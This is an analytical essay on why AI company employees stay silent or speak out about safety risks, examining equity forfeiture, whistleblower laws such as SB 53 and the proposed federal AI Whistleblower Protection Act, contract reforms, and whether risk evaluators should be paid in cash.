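Coxon was one of the silent employees until September 2026. At OpenAI he noticed when safety researchers such as Kokotajlo left, and a friend tried to persuade him that pretraining was dangerous work. He has said he stayed in it because he assumed governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they ever needed to. By his own account, a researcher who attributed his silence to his OpenAI equity would have been wrong.

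Other employees stay quiet because they disagree with the critics, or because they think of AI as a job and have no firm view about where it is heading. Some believe a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones, so public criticism could seem harmful to them as well as risky. Coxon is still unsure that he should have left. At Stanford he said he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back.

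Employees have reasons besides equity to fear speaking out. The Right to Warn signers said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover lawbreaking, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also points out. More than two months after Coxon resigned, AFP's reporter found that the publicity had taken a toll on him, though Coxon said he felt fine.

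Those who do speak out have reasons besides the value of their shares. Saunders resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions on its own. Coxon came to see AI risk as a political problem and wanted other researchers to demand different conditions. Critics can also gain an audience, or a job at a non-profit that shares their views. Coxon says the response surprised him, which suggests he did not resign to become famous.

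He also told the Stanford audience that AI companies talk about slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of staff. His opinion is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's view that Anthropic is trying its best. But if managers do worry about an exodus, the employees who could most easily afford to leave may be influencing them without speaking publicly.

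## What would make dissent less costly?

Most proposed remedies reduce only one part of the financial cost of dissent. The employee in the earlier calculation faced an expected cost of $256,000, made up of $150,000 from the risk of dismissal, $100,000 from the risk of losing her vested shares and $6,000 from a possible fall in the share price. The table gives estimates of how several remedies would change that total, again using invented probabilities.

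| Remedy | What changes for her | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $256,000 |
| Retaliation law that covers salary only | She may recover lost salary, which the sum leaves out | $256,000 |
| Retaliation law that covers equity | She has an even chance of recovering what dismissal cost her | $181,000 |
| Independent decisions on forfeiture | Her chance of losing vested shares falls from 5% to 1% | $176,000 |
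| Complete ban on taking critics' vested shares | That chance falls to zero | $156,000 |
| Equity-covering law and complete ban together | Both of the changes above | $81,000 |
| Cash pay instead of shares | She has no shares to lose | $0 |

Even in the last row, she could lose future salary. But the table suggests that a retaliation law does little to protect someone with a large unvested grant unless the law covers equity.

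### What the laws cover

Three US measures bear most directly on AI developers' staff.

| | SEC Rule 21F-17 | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2011 | In force since January 2026 | Pending in Congress |
| People protected | Anyone with information for the SEC | Employees, though only some may report dangers that break no law | Current and former employees and contractors |
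| Disclosures that count | Possible securities violations | Violations of law and certain catastrophic risks | Violations of federal law, security flaws and dangers the company has not properly addressed |
| Recovery of lost equity | None under the rule itself | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of breaking this rule. The SEC does not have to prove that an agreement stopped anyone from reporting, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by two non-profits that support the bill of that name.

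The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower reward. In the same month the investment firm D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million, partly because it had withheld deferred pay from departing employees until they declared that they had filed no complaints with the government. OpenAI used vested units in a similar way, although it demanded a promise about future conduct.

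These penalties do not compensate employees. Someone who reports to the SEC and loses her job can sue under the Dodd-Frank Act, which provides for reinstatement and double back pay but does not mention equity. Staff at listed companies can also use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud against shareholders and is meant to restore what they lost. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company listed, as well as a market for their shares.

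Securities law is poorly suited to most disputes about safety. A private startup can break it by misleading its investors or the employees who buy its shares. But a dangerous model concerns the SEC only if the company has deceived someone about it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may not make materially false statements about those risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

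The law protects any employee who reports to the authorities or a manager that she reasonably believes her company has broken one of these rules, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Employees can therefore raise some disagreements about safety as reports of lawbreaking. For example, OpenAI employees warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, but executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases, according to a New York Times report summarised in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An employee who believed that the weak oversight violated OpenAI's published framework could have reported it to California's attorney general.

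Under SB 53, only "covered employees" may report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. The law defines them as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This could mean a few members of a safety team or everyone who works on information security, and the Institute for Law & AI expects that courts may have to decide. Contractors generally fall outside the definition, and an engineer in pretraining, where Jacob Coxon spent nearly all his time at Anthropic, might well fall outside it too.

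Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report such risks inside the company. They must update the person who reported a concern every month and give directors a summary every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If anonymity lowered our employee's chance of dismissal from 25 percent to 5 percent, that part of her expected cost would fall from $150,000 to $30,000. But if only a small team can use the channel, managers may easily guess who wrote a report, and the law does not expressly forbid them to find out.

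If the company retaliates against an employee, she can ask a court to stop it, and the company has to prove it had a legitimate reason. The state's penalty is at most $10,000, so her lawsuit is the more serious threat. The law does not specify whether she can recover unvested equity, and Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as thin and contested. Courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost equity but have also called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, the court held that stock options are not wages.

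A court order that keeps an employee in her job during the lawsuit could avoid much of this problem. Her shares would continue to vest, and nobody would have to estimate what they might have been worth.

### The federal bill

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors, who could report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a manager. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force a whistleblower into arbitration before she sought relief.

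The bill forbids retaliation in the terms of "employment or post-employment". If a company excluded a former employee from a tender offer because she had reported a danger to Congress, she could argue that this phrase covers the exclusion. Ordinary employment law focuses on dismissal, so it could miss this kind of retaliation.

Under the bill, a successful whistleblower would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. The bill does not say whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows claims for vested and unvested shares, but they want Congress to say so, because uncertainty alone can deter people.

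The wording matters most to people who earn far more in shares than in salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If an engineer on that pay won her case after a year out of work, double her lost salary would roughly equal her total pay for the year. A longer-serving colleague might have a $300,000 salary and $1.2 million of shares vesting each year. Double back pay based on salary alone would give him $600,000 for a year in which he lost $1.5 million.

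The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Grassley tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

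If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Three of the bill's six original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the change won't necessarily hurt its chances.

Another proposal, a draft federal AI package, could weaken California's law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the package would override for three years state rules on how companies build models, and would move frontier safety laws such as California's to the federal level. California's general whistleblower law might survive, but employees could report violations of fewer state safety rules.

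### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve no lawbreaking. SB 53 also protects people who report catastrophic risks, but it defines them narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. In that incident, a model must also help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

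A safety researcher might believe that criminals could use her company's new model to attack hospital computers, and that 30 patients could die. SB 53 does not protect her if she reports this, unless the company has also broken a law. Thirty deaths are too few to qualify, and an attack directed by people would not qualify at any scale. By contrast, the Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's whistleblower protections cover significant harm to even one person.

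The federal bill would probably cover the researcher, since it protects reports that a company has failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. But Gitau and colleagues object to this wording because she might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and her employer could cite almost any response as a defence. They suggest protecting reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees already does.

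Neither measure expressly protects someone who goes to the press or posts a warning online. Coxon would therefore have had little protection if he had published his posts on X while still employed, especially since he was criticising a race between companies and not reporting a specific danger. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They acknowledge that direct protection for going public would be new in the United States.

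There are good reasons to put conditions on legal protection for public criticism. A company needs to protect its trade secrets, and a law that protected every public criticism would make it hard to dismiss anyone who had posted one. But regulators often have no power to act on a danger that breaks no law, and in those cases a right to tell them gives an employee little reason to take the risk.

It can also be hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to the objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell from the timing who is right.

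The bill would require a whistleblower to show only that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can prove otherwise. California already has a similar presumption. Such a presumption would not help someone whose objection the law did not protect.

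Employees can also raise lawful concerns with outside reviewers, who check whether a company follows its own safety policies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) says that staff may tell these reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. Answering a reviewer's question is less confrontational than making an accusation, and if the reviewer interviews 40 people, managers may not know who raised a problem. Homewood and colleagues also warn that employees may censor themselves in these interviews.

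Such reviews may become more common. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord with President Trump that commits their companies to using independent external auditors. Employees who speak to these auditors will need clear protection. The federal bill would protect reports to certain people who work for the employer and can investigate misconduct, but a court would have to decide whether a hired auditor is one of those people.

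### Contract terms that companies could change

Companies can remove some costs of dissent without waiting for a new law. The table lists what three AI developers are publicly known to have done.

| Reform | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX, which owns xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism | Dropped from standard exit papers in 2024, though some mutual promises remain | Dropped from standard agreements in 2024 | No known commitment |
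| Longer exercise windows | Not relevant to profit units or RSUs | No known commitment | No known commitment |
| Equal access to share sales | Same sales limit for former staff since 2024, but current staff have priority | First-day sales after the listing open to former staff | No known commitment before its listing |
| Independent decisions on forfeiture | No known commitment | No known commitment | The company decides |

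A ban on non-disparagement terms would help most when someone leaves. It would remove the $1 million expected loss that the departing employee in the earlier example faced for refusing to promise silence. It would not help a current employee who fears dismissal, and it would leave confidentiality agreements in place.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published policy on managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised that any non-disparagement clause would not stop people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause existed. The second promise matters because OpenAI's terms stayed secret for years. But a company can rewrite its policy, so employees would be safer if these promises were in their contracts, where they could enforce them.

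Gitau and colleagues propose a legal version of the same reform. The federal bill would prevent a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against someone who has already made a protected report. Their proposal would also ban using or keeping an agreement that could discourage reporting, as Rule 21F-17 does for reports to the SEC. This would help the larger number of people who never test whether a threat is enforceable.

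Longer exercise windows would protect employees with vested options who resign in protest or lose their jobs for objecting, unless the company cancels their options for misconduct. The engineer in the first example needed $260,000 within 90 days to keep the value of her options. If she had ten years, she could wait until she was able to sell some shares and pay from the proceeds.

A longer window for exercising options after leaving has less benefit once a company lists and its lock-up ends, because an employee who leaves can then exercise and sell on the same day. Longer windows also leave the company with more unexercised options outstanding, and they make it easier to leave, which may not increase criticism inside the company.

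Equal access to share sales prevents a company from using a sale to reward silence. OpenAI's promise makes access only partly equal, since former employees can sell less than current staff when investors don't want all the shares on offer. A fairer rule would cut everyone's sale by the same proportion. If holders offered $1.5 billion of shares and investors wanted $1 billion, each person would sell two-thirds of what they had offered. OpenAI could still let current staff sell first for practical reasons, as long as it reserved a proportionate part of the money for everyone else.

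A company and its employees could also agree in advance on an independent arbitrator to decide whether an employee has done anything that justifies forfeiture. The company could pay the fee and bear the burden of proof. But an honest arbitrator cannot protect an employee from a badly written rule. If the contract treats every leak of confidential information as misconduct, an employee who leaks evidence of danger could lose her shares even after a fair hearing.

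### Should safety staff own shares?

Paying people in cash instead of equity would remove the financial stake. In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed that AI developers pay their risk evaluators in cash. He pointed out that these companies pay nearly all their staff largely in equity, including the people who judge whether a new model is safe to release. If those people raise the alarm and the company delays the model, their shares may fall in value.

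The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that, on balance, AI companies should pay evaluators in cash. He also set out what he considered the strongest objection, though he did not fully endorse it. Colleagues have more reason to believe an evaluator who recommends a delay if she owns shares, because she loses money by recommending it. They may also accept an unwelcome decision more readily from someone who shares their interests than from someone they see as an outsider.

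In an invented example, an evaluator assesses 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. If she is paid only in cash, she warns about 18 of the dangerous models and 8 of the safe ones, so 69 percent of her warnings are right. If she owns shares, she is more reluctant to warn, and flags 12 dangerous models and 2 safe ones. Her warnings are then right 86 percent of the time, but she misses 8 dangerous models instead of 2.

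Equity can therefore make warnings more convincing but rarer. Which effect matters more depends on why a company might release a dangerous model. If evaluators fail to speak up, paying them in cash is better. If they speak up and managers ignore them, equity could be better, because more credible warnings could be worth missing a few.

One critic replied that an evaluator's loyalty or sacrifice should not matter, because the company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk. Greenblatt agreed in principle but did not expect companies to work that well. Even so, a company can make a cash-paid evaluator's warning more credible by asking a second team to check it, which is possible only if the evaluator gives the warning.

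Paying risk evaluators in cash instead of equity seems affordable. One participant in the discussion estimated that replacing the equity of 1,000 engineers would cost about $600 million a year. Only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and replacing the equity of 50 people at the same rate would cost about $30 million a year. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Senior managers often make the final decision on a release and usually own far more shares than the safety team, so paying only the testers in cash would leave the largest conflict of interest.

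The debate resumed in late 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on the character and values of its Claude models. Scholl asked why he was comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith agreed that it created a real conflict of interest and said he did not want it to influence his decisions. But he also valued the money, to give away and for security and freedom. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

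Carlsmith also worried that a general rule could make it harder to recruit safety staff. If they had to give up equity without receiving equivalent cash, their jobs would pay much less than jobs that make models more capable, and researchers who care about both safety and money might choose the better-paid work. This worry does not apply to Scholl's proposal if the cash fully replaces the equity.

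In a boom, however, full replacement is hard to define. A researcher who held $1 million of Anthropic shares at the time of its early 2026 tender offer would have had about $3.9 million at the listing price, while a colleague who took $1 million in cash instead would still have had $1 million, plus any return from investing it. Candidates who expect that kind of growth will see equal cash as a pay cut. A company could offer them more cash, or pay part of their salary into a broad investment fund whose value does not depend on the company's success.

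Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their equity to charity, doubted that the equity affected their judgement much. They thought friends, colleagues and the wish to keep a respected job were much stronger sources of bias. A critic answered that people don't always notice what influences them. Both points are plausible, and research on motivated reasoning supports the critic. But an evaluator who gives up her shares removes only part of the pressure if she still spends every day with colleagues who own them.

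Whether an evaluator should own equity may also depend on whom she needs to persuade. Colleagues might listen more closely to someone who would lose money alongside them, while outsiders who suspect AI companies of exaggerating danger may trust her more if she owns no shares. Companies could use both, with shareholders on the internal team and cash-paid reviewers reporting to the board or the public.

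Employees paid in cash can still be dismissed. A well-paid evaluator can still fear for her salary, as Carlsmith noted, and if the company pays much of it as a bonus after two years, she again stands to lose a large sum by leaving early. Paying her monthly and guaranteeing six months' pay after a dismissal would make it easier for her to report bad news.

### Rewards and legal funds

Rewards increase what an employee may gain from reporting. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. If our employee had a 5 percent chance of a reward, the reward would have to be at least $5.12 million to match her expected cost of $256,000. The SEC would then need to collect between $17 million and $51 million, depending on the percentage it paid her.

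Her true chance may be higher or lower. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people, or about one for every 530 tips. Many tips are of little use, so an insider with good documents should have a better chance, though she may still wait years for the money.

Penalties under the new AI laws are too small to support rewards like these. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent reward would be at most $300,000, and a 5 percent chance of receiving that would be worth $15,000. California does not pay such rewards, and the federal bill does not include any either.

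Gitau and colleagues want companies that retaliate to pay up to 1 percent of their worldwide revenue, which would be $500 million for a company with $50 billion of revenue. If lawmakers set penalties for safety violations on a similar scale, a whistleblower who received 10 percent could get $50 million, more than most employees' equity. Beri and Baker argue that AI whistleblowers should get a higher percentage than the SEC pays, unless penalties are so large that a smaller share would compensate them for the careers they may give up. They add that the reward must stay below the penalty, because otherwise a company and a whistleblower could stage a violation and share the profit.

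Whistleblower rewards are a share of the penalty a company pays, so they do nothing for an employee who objects to lawful conduct. They could help expose a company that lies about its safety tests, but they wouldn't help an employee who objects because the company openly plans to do very few.

A legal fund can help even if it is much smaller than the equity at stake. Suppose our employee lost $600,000 of equity when she was dismissed, a lawsuit would cost her $300,000, and she has a 40 percent chance of winning the full $600,000.

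| Who pays for the lawsuit | Her average gain from suing |
|---|---|
| She does | −$60,000 |
| The company does if she wins, and she does if she loses | $60,000 |
| A legal fund does | $240,000 |

SB 53 lets courts award lawyers' fees to employees who win, according to a CalMatters bill summary. Suppose an employee has a 60 percent chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost her $300,000 in legal fees. The possible fee award makes suing worthwhile on average, but few people could risk that much money after losing their job. A fund that paid the legal fees would remove that risk. It could support 20 such lawsuits for $6 million, half of what it would cost to replace the 20 employees' lost equity.

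The AI Whistleblower Initiative, one of the two non-profits behind the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, offers defence grants and helps insiders find lawyers, some of whom work for free. It also lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. This could help an employee decide whether her concern is justified before she risks anything. But many AI researchers work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so even with legal funding, dismissal could force them to leave the country while they are still fighting for their shares.

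### Which remedies have been tested?

The best evidence is about the cost of losing a job. Employees filed more safety complaints when US states raised unemployment benefits, which supports guaranteeing pay after a dismissal. But nobody has measured how guaranteed pay affects people with millions of dollars in shares.

Some evidence also supports rewards. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that money makes people more likely to report wrongdoing, though results were mixed on whether it weakens their moral reasons for doing so. The SEC's whistleblower programme helped recover more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, but some of the whistleblowers might have come forward without a reward. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, only four people used a process that could have paid them.

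Narrow wording can undermine a retaliation law, as it did in the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Two senators complained that the US Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries. SB 53, which has been in force for less than a year, could run into similar trouble because its definition of a covered employee is vague.

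The SEC has repeatedly penalised companies for restrictive agreements, so Rule 21F-17 is clearly enforceable. It is less clear how many more people reported wrongdoing as a result. OpenAI's decision to release former staff from their promises could help test non-disparagement bans, but nobody has published a comparison of the people it released with those who remained bound.

No leading AI developer is known to have tried paying its risk evaluators only in cash. A company could test whether equity affects assessments, without changing anyone's contract, by asking staff who hold shares and outsiders paid in cash to assess the same models separately. If the staff consistently rated the models as safer, equity could be the reason, but so could loyalty or better knowledge of the models. To isolate the effect of equity, the company could randomly assign pay with or without equity to new evaluators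 willing to accept either, then compare their assessments over several releases.
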